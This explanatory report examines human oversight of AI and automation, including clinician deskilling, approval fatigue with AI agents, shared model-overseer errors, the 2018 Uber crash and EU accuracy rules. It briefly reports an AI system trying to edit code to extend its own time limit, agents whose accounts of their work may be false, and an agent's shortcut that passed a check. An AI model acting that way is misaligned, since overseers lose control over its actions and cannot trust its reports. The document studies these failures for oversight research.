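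She also takes a greater personal risk when she disagrees. If she approves a wrong refusal, she has followed the system's recommendation, as most of her colleagues would have, but if she overrules a correct one, the mistake is hers and her written reasons are on file. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on the machine. In his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors.

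Even so, an agency shouldn't necessarily make overrides effortless. Most of the model's outputs are correct, so requiring caseworkers to stop and give reasons may prevent many mistaken overrides. Allegheny County's call workers overrode faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. The burden should deter bad overrides more than good ones, but an agency can't tell from its override rate whether it does. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality.

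### Practice

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with automation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace concern about it to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, but she still has to take over when it fails. A reviewer who has lost the skill is less likely to notice what the system missed, even if she can confirm what it found.

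Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because hospitals already measure how well doctors do it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

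The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other results from the same study are less alarming. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. The doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after.

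The study was also observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but got used to searching less carefully, which would be just as bad for the patient but perhaps easier to reverse.

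In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors using AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. They don't think this shift is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

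A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The table compares unaided examinations before and after exposure to AI. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of finding something were lower afterwards.

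| Doctors | Before AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The apparent improvement among the inexperienced doctors is misleading, because those with low detection rates did few of the later examinations. The odds ratio is close to 1 after adjustment for differences between doctors.

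The Norwegian trial is evidence against a large general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Like the Polish study, it wasn't randomised. The two studies also used different AI products and different measures. Both results could be right if exposure to AI mainly makes doctors miss small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. This explanation would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland, but neither study tested it.

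### AI agents

All of these conditions are harder to meet when people oversee an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools and limited human direction. An agent might search a company's files, write a program, run it and send the results to a client. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person using an agent usually also has to oversee it. She wants the job finished, and every objection delays her own work. The agent produces plans, messages and tool commands faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for her permission to continue. After enough requests, she may approve them without paying much attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

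*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. It distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent assessments.

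One of the laboratory's tasks shows why auditing is necessary. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used the speeds of a single fly, which happened to be close to the group average. Even a reviewer who knew the right answer would have passed this result, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with the next set of flies.

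Reviewing an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. An overseer can't safely save that time by asking an agent to explain what it did, because its account can be incomplete or false.

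Someone overseeing an agent while it runs has to notice a mistake before the agent builds on it, so she needs a few telling signs rather than a complete log. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had such a sign for a task in which the agent classified whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls, and if that doesn't happen, something went wrong earlier.

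Ryo also knew of an error that this plot wouldn't reveal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without reporting an error, and the plot still looks plausible. To suspect the error, an overseer has to know how the analysis works, and she may lose that knowledge if agents do all her analyses. Ryo's team examined runs after they had finished, so the case shows what a live overseer would need to look for, but not how often she would catch it in time.

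Steering moves the user's work to the start of the run, when they can restrict which files an agent may open, set a budget, or spell out the method. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to spell out. With sparse instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. With detailed instructions, the scientists had already done much of the thinking they wanted to test, and the run cost more. Limits can also fail if the agent can change them. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

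Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also worry that beginners who use agents will never learn the skills needed to check them. This is plausible, but they are arguing for a position, and their evidence comes largely from older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own reports. The Norwegian colonoscopy results are a reason not to treat the loss of skill as inevitable. More reliable agents won't necessarily solve the problem, because people grow complacent when an agent is nearly always right, as Passi and Singh point out.

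### Who takes the blame

An overseer who misses an error in these conditions may still be held responsible for it, which makes her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish wrote that this can happen by accident or by design.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of this kind. A driver sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake without touching either, because touching them would switch off the self-driving system. She had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as, among other things,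 a vehicle and a bicycle. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

The driver was partly to blame. She had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and might have seen the pedestrian without a warning if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and investigators found that the company had a poor safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues report that the driver was nonetheless held criminally and civilly liable, while Uber was not.

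Green argues that nominal oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt when an agency is first deciding whether to use it. By promising that a human will review every decision, the agency can seem to answer its critics without having to fix or abandon the algorithm. A signature can also make an automated decision look considered. A doctor had signed Van Terheyden's refusal letter, which said that his test was "not medically necessary".

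Whether nominal oversight does harm in this way depends on what the agency would have done without it. Michigan's MIDAS was wrong far more often in cases no person had reviewed. An agency determined to use an algorithm may do less damage with a weak reviewer than with none. Green's argument is stronger where the promise of human judgment gets the algorithm accepted, as with COMPAS scores in Wisconsin's courts.

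## When the model and its overseer fail together

Suppose a hospital's software misses 5 percent of the cancers on mammograms, and the radiologist who reads the same images misses 10 percent. If the two failures are independent, meaning that the radiologist is as likely to miss a cancer the software found as one it missed, then multiplying the rates gives the share of cancers that both miss, which is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. But the share may be higher, because a small, faint tumour may be hard for both of them to see, and a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at an image it has left unmarked.

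### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through this problem for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms so that the radiologist will examine them. They considered only patients who have cancer. If the radiologist searches the images separately, the tumour goes unnoticed only when both she and the software miss it:

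probability that both miss = (software's average miss rate × radiologist's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates across cases

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if the software and the radiologist tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to find the cancers the other misses. If it is zero, the manager's multiplication is correct.

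For a given cancer, let m be the chance that the software misses it and h the chance that the radiologist does. If neither influences the other, the chance that both miss it is m × h. The hospital wants the average of m × h over all its cancers, which equals the average of m times the average of h, plus the covariance of m and h.

As a made-up example, suppose a quarter of the cancers are faint. The software misses 14 percent of the faint ones and 2 percent of the rest, for an average of 5 percent. The radiologist misses 28 percent of the faint ones and 4 percent of the rest, for an average of 10 percent. The cancers that both miss are then about 3.9 percent of the faint ones and 0.08 percent of the rest, or 1.04 percent overall. That is about twice what the manager expected, although both average miss rates were correct.

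A different radiologist, who misses 4 percent of the faint cancers and 12 percent of the rest, still misses 10 percent overall, but only 0.32 percent of cancers get past both her and the software. Although she is no better than her colleague on her own, pairing her with this software catches more cancers.

The expression e(1 − r) still holds for the errors a reviewer lets through, because the correction rate r covers only cases where the model is wrong. Using the reviewer's general accuracy for r is a mistake. For example, the first radiologist finds 90 percent of all cancers, but only 79 percent of those the software misses.

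Engineers met the same problem in software that involved no human judgment. To protect against bugs, several teams can write the same program separately and compare the results, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of this idea. Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 theory explains why. Some inputs are harder than others, so even independently written programs tend to fail on the same ones.

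If two programs find the same inputs hard to the same degree, the covariance equals the variance of that difficulty, which can't be negative. The programs therefore fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard. A person and a model could do better, because they may find different inputs hard. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors make mistakes when they are tired or have recently seen a similar patient, while a large language model may invent facts or change its answer when the same information comes in a different order. They consider it plausible that these different weaknesses cause errors on different patients, but they want hospitals to check.

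### An audit of shared errors

To do so, a hospital would have its clinicians diagnose a set of past or current cases without the model. It would then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against a reference diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
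| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, or about seven cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 15 cases, or 1.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 2.5), 2.1 times the expected number.

The same table gives a rough upper limit on the correction rate. Of the 75 cases the model got wrong, the clinicians got 60 right on their own. A hospital should therefore expect them to correct at most 80 percent of the model's errors, even though their general accuracy is 90 percent, and fewer if they are inclined to believe the model. Amoei and colleagues therefore want the hospital to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers.

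Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if it and its overseer share more than 1.2 times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. An audit of 1,000 cases is too small to apply this limit. Even a pair with perfectly independent errors would share about seven, and chance could easily make that eight or nine. By the paper's calculation, such a pair would pass 3 percent of the time with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of the time with 20,000. Few hospitals could find 20,000 cases and establish the correct diagnosis for each.

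A worse model can also have a better ratio. A model that was wrong in 30 percent of cases, with errors independent of the clinicians' errors, would pass in a large enough audit. But the model and the clinician would both be wrong in 2.85 percent of cases, nearly twice as many as in the example. Amoei and colleagues avoid this by also requiring the model to be accurate. They want a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. As far as they know, nobody has published such an audit of a language model on a hospital's own cases.

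A high count of shared errors isn't enough to identify their causes. Some cases are hard for both the model and its overseer. The overseer may also adopt the model's mistake, or the two may perform poorly in the same places or the same months. A fault or an attack can disable both.

### Cases that are hard for both

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) examined 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. All the women had been screened before, and both radiologists had reported the earlier images as normal. Expert reviewers re-examined those images and judged that in about a quarter of the cases the cancer had been visible and the radiologists should have acted on it.

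Two AI models did worse on these overlooked cancers than on the rest. One found 83 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the others, and the second found 80 percent, compared with 87 percent. The models therefore missed the overlooked cancers about 1.6 times as often as the rest. They also did worse on cancers whose location two radiologists had disagreed about.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to the two radiologists could catch more than 80 percent of the cancers they now miss. That is probably too optimistic. The models also found nearly 90 percent of the cancers that the reviewers couldn't see on the earlier images, so the researchers must have tested them on the later images, where radiologists had found the cancer too. The results suggest that some tumours are harder for both people and software to find, but they don't show how many the software would have found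 at the earlier screening.

Written cases give a more direct measure of the overlap between physicians' and models' errors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 short case descriptions with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians worked without AI, and each physician or model could list up to five diagnoses. Individual physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49 percent of cases, and the models left it out in 34 to 54 percent.

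Zöller and colleagues stress how much physicians' errors differed from models' errors. Combining one physician's list with one model's, weighted by each source's past accuracy, gave better results than either list alone. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong answer than two models were. This is useful for oversight because disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, which an overseer could not tell if both gave the same wrong diagnosis.

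Physicians and the best model tended to miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the diagnosis in 17 percent of cases, but the published figures imply about 24 percent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases but in only about 30 percent of those the model missed, so even a physician who ignored the model's answer would have failed to correct most of its errors. The cases came from an online platform whose editors may have chosen them for their educational value, and ordinary patients are probably easier to diagnose.

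A smaller study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 rare orthopaedic diseases. The model diagnosed 36 of the 40 cases correctly. Most of the senior physicians, and most of the less experienced ones, were also wrong in all four cases it got wrong. After the physicians had seen the model's suggestions, most of the senior ones got one of the four right.

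Four errors are far too few to generalise from, but they do show that a shared failure rate can be low simply because the model is good, even when the overseer corrects almost none of the model's errors. This may become more common if better models stop making the mistakes that any competent person would notice. Language models might also find the same cases hard as people do, because they learn from text that people wrote. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors.

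### Errors that the overseer takes from the model

The covariance formula assumes that the radiologist searches each image as she would have done without the software. Strigini and colleagues doubted that radiologists really work this way, even when told to, so they also described a process in which she sees the software's marks from the start:

P(she fails) = P(she fails | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(she fails | software fails) × P(software fails)

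The vertical bar means "given that". If she is just as likely to fail whether the software succeeds or fails, her failures are independent of the software's on average. The more her failure rate rises when the software fails, the more closely her results follow the software's.

A hospital that finds such a rise can't immediately blame deference, the overseer's habit of going along with the model, because, as Strigini and colleagues note, the software may fail mostly on hard-to-detect cancers that she would have missed anyway. If she is deferring, the hospital might change when or how she sees the software's marks, but if the cancers are hard for both her and the software, it needs another kind of test or a reader with different skills.

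Researchers can separate the two explanations with an experiment in which they choose where the model goes wrong, as Qazi and colleagues did in Pakistan. Both groups of physicians diagnosed the same patients, so hard cases can't explain why the group whose AI advice contained errors did worse.

A model can also copy a person's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing the clinician's. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 percent of the time when it answered second, and 3 percent when it answered first. A hospital that uses a model for a second opinion may therefore mistake a copy of the clinician's opinion for independent confirmation.

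### Places where both are weak

Many clinics have no specialist to check a model's output, or have one with far too many patients. The law professor Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that medical AI should depend less on overextended clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks systems that need less oversight from them could bring medical expertise to more patients at lower cost. He wants regulators and medical organisations to test how well these systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and wants experts to check random samples once the systems are in use.

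The model may be weak in the same clinic, because its developers trained it on images of other patients, taken on other machines. The two models in Jiang and colleagues' study were trained in New York on mammograms from two manufacturers' equipment, while the Australian images came from the equipment of several more. The models located 71 and 72 percent of the Australian cancers before retraining, and 87 and 90 percent after the researchers retrained them on local images. A university could do this retraining, but a small clinic probably lacks the images and the staff, and may never learn that its copy of the model performs worse than advertised.

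Suppose a model is wrong in 3 percent of cases at a city hospital, where specialists correct 60 percent of its errors, and in 8 percent at a rural clinic, where an overworked doctor corrects 20 percent. Errors then go uncorrected in 1.2 percent of cases at the hospital and 6.4 percent at the clinic. If both places treat the same number of people, the true average is 3.8 percent, but a regulator who multiplied the average error rate by the average share left uncorrected would get 3.3 percent. That mistake is fairly small, and the larger problem is that neither average shows that the clinic's patients face more than five times the risk of the hospital's patients.

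Price's proposal would at least stop a developer from counting on a specialist who isn't there. But testing the model at the city hospital, even without clinicians, would still overstate how well it works at the rural clinic. Taking the clinic's doctor out of the process would also let through the errors she does correct.

### A bad month at the benefits agency

A model and its overseers can perform poorly at the same times, just as they can in the same places. In an ordinary month at the hypothetical benefits agency, the model is wrong on 3 percent of the 10,000 claims, or 300. The caseworkers correct 40 percent of these errors and let the other 180 through.

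Then the government changes the rules on what counts as income. The model was trained on claims decided under the old rules, so its error rate rises to 9 percent. The caseworkers are still learning the new rules too, and they spend much of the day on the phone with confused claimants. Their correction rate falls to 20 percent. The model makes 900 wrong proposals, and 720 of them go uncorrected.

If the model alone had got worse, 540 errors would have got through. If the caseworkers alone had got worse, 240 would have. Adding these separate increases of 360 and 60 to the usual 180 gives 600 errors. The other 120, which bring the total to 720, arise because the weaker review applies to more errors.

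The agency might not notice. The caseworkers correct 180 errors that month, up from 120, so a manager who counts corrections will think their work has improved. Over a year with eleven ordinary months and this bad one, the model's error rate is 3.5 percent and the caseworkers' correction rate is 36 percent, so the year looks only slightly worse than usual.

The rule change caused both the drift and the overload. If they had unrelated causes, they would seldom occur in the same month. A recession or an epidemic could also cause both, by bringing in unfamiliar cases and raising the caseload.

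### The physicians and the failing heart-sound AI

An overseer who noticed the model getting worse could warn the agency or start checking more carefully. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

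In the first stage the physicians were right 81.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In the second and third stages they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians had done on the same recordings before seeing its recommendations. By the last stage, where every recommendation was wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58.3 percent, which is also the share of the AI's errors they corrected. Tossing a coin between the two possible answers would have corrected 50 percent.

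Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers didn't change significantly over the four stages, so the recordings weren't getting harder. These participants had often chosen the right answer at first and then changed it after seeing the recommendation.

Schlicker and colleagues expected that committing to an answer before seeing the recommendation would protect people from bad advice. Overall it made no difference, and in the last stage the people who answered first did worse, with 52.1 percent correct compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the recommendation first.

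Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline. Participants' trust in the AI fell slightly, but their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner, even among those whose unaided answers were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led physicians to question themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

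The experiment exaggerates in some ways. No hospital is likely to use an AI that is wrong every time, and a real decline might be slower or come and go. In the last stage the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken, but this makes that stage harder to interpret. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, and apparently didn't learn which of their answers were right. A hospital might learn this after a few weeks, when patients come back. On the other hand, these physicians had no patients waiting, and they had used the AI for only ten recordings, rather than months, before it started to fail.

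Unlike the caseworkers, the physicians were not overloaded, and their skill was intact. The AI's decline was enough to worsen their results, so an agency can't assume that its correction rate will hold when the model gets worse.

### Faults and attacks that reach both

A model and its overseer often depend on the same data, network and screen. If a hospital files a scan under the wrong patient's name, the software and the radiologist may both read the scan correctly and still give the patient someone else's diagnosis. Neither can correct an error in information that both take as given, however differently they reason. Allegheny County's call workers could check their risk tool's faulty inputs against the family's records, but an error in those records could have misled them too.

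An attacker can deliberately make a model and its overseer fail together. A forged document might deceive both the model and the clerk who checks its output, and a flood of false alarms could keep the overseer busy while the model processes something harmful. Schlicker and colleagues cite research on "dual denial of decision" attacks, which target human-AI teams.

An audit of past cases estimates how often the model and its overseer both fail on the cases that normally arrive. An attacker looks for cases on which both fail and submits as many as possible, so a shared error rate of 1.5 percent last year is weak evidence that the rate will be low during an attack.

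### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had several safeguards, and none of them worked. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car, a modified Volvo, hit the pedestrian just before 10 p.m. on a dry road with street lighting.

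The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The system tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path, according to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, and that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The operator, who was supposed to step in, was watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019). The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

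Uber's precautions were also weak. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two. Fortune adds that the Uber unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The failure of Uber's system to detect a pedestrian and the operator's failure to watch the road were not independent, because an operator who seldom has to intervene has little reason to keep watching. So even if each failure was rare, Uber could not conclude that the two would almost never happen together. By removing the second operator, Uber also removed the person most likely to notice that the first had stopped looking at the road.

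After the crash, Uber changed the software and told investigators that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Braking that early would probably have saved her life, but the new software would not have made the operator look up if it had failed to recognise something else.

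## What testing the model leaves unrepaired

Better software helps a supervised system a great deal, and an organisation has to test software to know whether it is better. Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between a model that is wrong on 10 percent of claims and one that is wrong on 3 percent. With its present caseworkers, the worse model would lead to 690 wrong decisions a month and the better one to 277. A performance standard that capped errors at 3 percent would exclude the worse model, leaving the caseworkers 300 wrong proposals to catch instead of 1,000. Sometimes a crude test is enough, and checking 50 of MIDAS's fraud findings by hand before Michigan started using it would probably have led anyone who did so to stop it.

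### Article 15 and its missing numbers

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means that a system copes with errors, inconsistencies and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The provider must also guard against attacks, such as tampering with the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to fool it. These duties start on the same dates as the human oversight duties in Article 14.

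The article doesn't set a maximum error rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for areas including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Standards are voluntary, but providers have a reason to follow them. If a provider follows one that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a "presumption of conformity".

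The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exception, a draft that does well in its public consultation can skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia, one of the national bodies, closed its comment period on the accuracy and robustness draft on 6 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists that standard as published and the risk-management and trustworthiness drafts as still under development.

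Even a finished accuracy standard probably won't specify how many missed haemorrhages are too many for a hospital, because the draft sets high-level requirements for AI systems in general. Article 15 also concerns the AI system alone, not the system and its overseer together. A provider could therefore declare a low and accurate error rate without knowing how many wrong results reach patients.

### The cancers that a perfect aid leaves behind

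Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example of how far apart those two figures can be. The aid is the mammogram-marking software described earlier, and the reader is the radiologist, who decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The numbers again cover only women who have cancer. They are invented, but Strigini and colleagues consider their general size realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
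|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a cancer that the aid marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses a cancer that the aid didn't mark | 18% | 90% |

The reader misses 14.3 percent of the easy cancers (0.93 × 14% + 0.07 × 18%) and 60.5 percent of the difficult ones. The average miss rate, weighted by how common each kind is, is 18.9 percent.

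Strigini and colleagues calculated how patients would fare if developers could cut the aid's misses to a tenth for only one kind of cancer, taking each kind in turn. The aid's own miss rates and the result for a perfect aid follow from the same figures.

| Version of the aid | Cancers the aid misses | Cancers the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Present version | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| A tenth of the misses on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
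| A tenth of the misses on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| No misses at all | 0% | 16.6% |

Improving the aid on easy cancers would more than halve its miss rate, but only about 23 more of every 10,000 women with cancer would be recalled. Improving it on difficult cancers would lead to about 185 more recalls, although the aid would score worse than the first version when tested alone. A regulator that required the aid to miss no more than 5 percent of cancers would approve the first version and reject the second.

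The difference comes from how the reader responds to the aid's marks. She finds most easy cancers with or without a mark, so a mark lowers her miss rate on them by only 4 percentage points. On difficult cancers, a mark lowers it by 50 points.

Even with a perfect aid, 16.6 percent of cancers go undetected, because the reader sometimes looks at a correctly marked tumour and decides that it is harmless. To lower that figure, the hospital has to change something about the reader or her role. Similarly, if the benefits agency's model never made a mistake, caseworkers who overrule 1 percent of correct proposals would still produce 100 wrong decisions a month.

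Even the table's gain from 18.9 to 17.1 percent may overstate what a better aid would achieve. Some of the 50-point difference may come from especially hard cancers, which the aid usually fails to mark and the reader would miss anyway.

A standard for missed cancers needs a companion standard for false alarms, because an aid that marked everything would never miss a tumour but no reader could use it.

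### What people do when errors become rare

The table is based on the assumption that the reader behaves the same way however good the aid is. Strigini and colleagues warn that the reader might unconsciously become less attentive if the aid seemed more dependable.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" explains why this worry extends beyond mammograms. Engineers give a decision to a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. She can't redo the computer's work in the time available, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the human judgment that the engineers didn't think was good enough. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

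A better model also makes errors rare for a caseworker at the benefits agency, who reads files rather than a display. Each of the agency's five caseworkers handles 2,000 claims a month. If the model is wrong 3 percent of the time, she receives about three wrong proposals every working day. At 0.1 percent, she receives two a month, about a thousand sound proposals apart.

In research on older kinds of automation, people generally detected more failures when a system failed more often. They neglected reliable systems mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do in most offices and hospitals. Newer evidence on AI, such as Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, suggests the same pattern, but there is less of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers supervising coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and then struggled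 to find and fix even simple faults.

Inattention rarely cancels the whole benefit of a much better model. The agency's caseworkers now let 180 of 300 wrong proposals through each month. If the model's error rate fell from 3 to 1 percent, it would make only 100 wrong proposals, so fewer would get through even if the caseworkers corrected none. Inattention can outweigh a smaller improvement. If the error rate fell only to 2 percent and the correction rate fell from 40 to 5 percent, 190 wrong proposals would get through, more than now. The total number of wrong decisions might still fall, because less attentive caseworkers would probably also overrule fewer correct proposals.

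In cancer screening, readers may not change their behavior much. Fewer than 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, so a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year sees fewer than 50 cancers. In the example, the aid fails to mark about five of them. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers would notice if this number fell. The danger is greater where the overseer constantly sees the model get things right and quickly learns when it is wrong, because she can then tell how much checking she can skip.

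### Test cases and real cases

A test result applies to cases like the ones in the test. Price, whose proposals for medical AI came up earlier, cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. According to The Regulatory Review, it had learned to detect features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of illness.

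A developer could easily miss such a fault, even after taking the usual precaution of testing the model on images set aside during training. Suppose staff at the hospital X-ray the sickest patients on a particular machine, which leaves a faint trace on the image. A model that recognises the trace will do well on the training images and equally well on the ones set aside, because the same staff took them on the same machines. More images from that hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developer would need images from elsewhere.

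Drift is another problem. Systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much worse when the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020 because hospitals suddenly had very different patients (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*).

How hospitals use a model can differ too. A university hospital may have the staff to follow up its warnings, while staff at a small hospital may ignore them along with other alarms. Most reports about AI devices to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, concerned technical faults. But Price cites an analysis which found that problems with how people used the device, or how it fitted into their work, were four times as likely to harm a patient. The ratio is rough because the reports are an incomplete record, but it suggests that testing only the software in a laboratory misses some of the most harmful failures.

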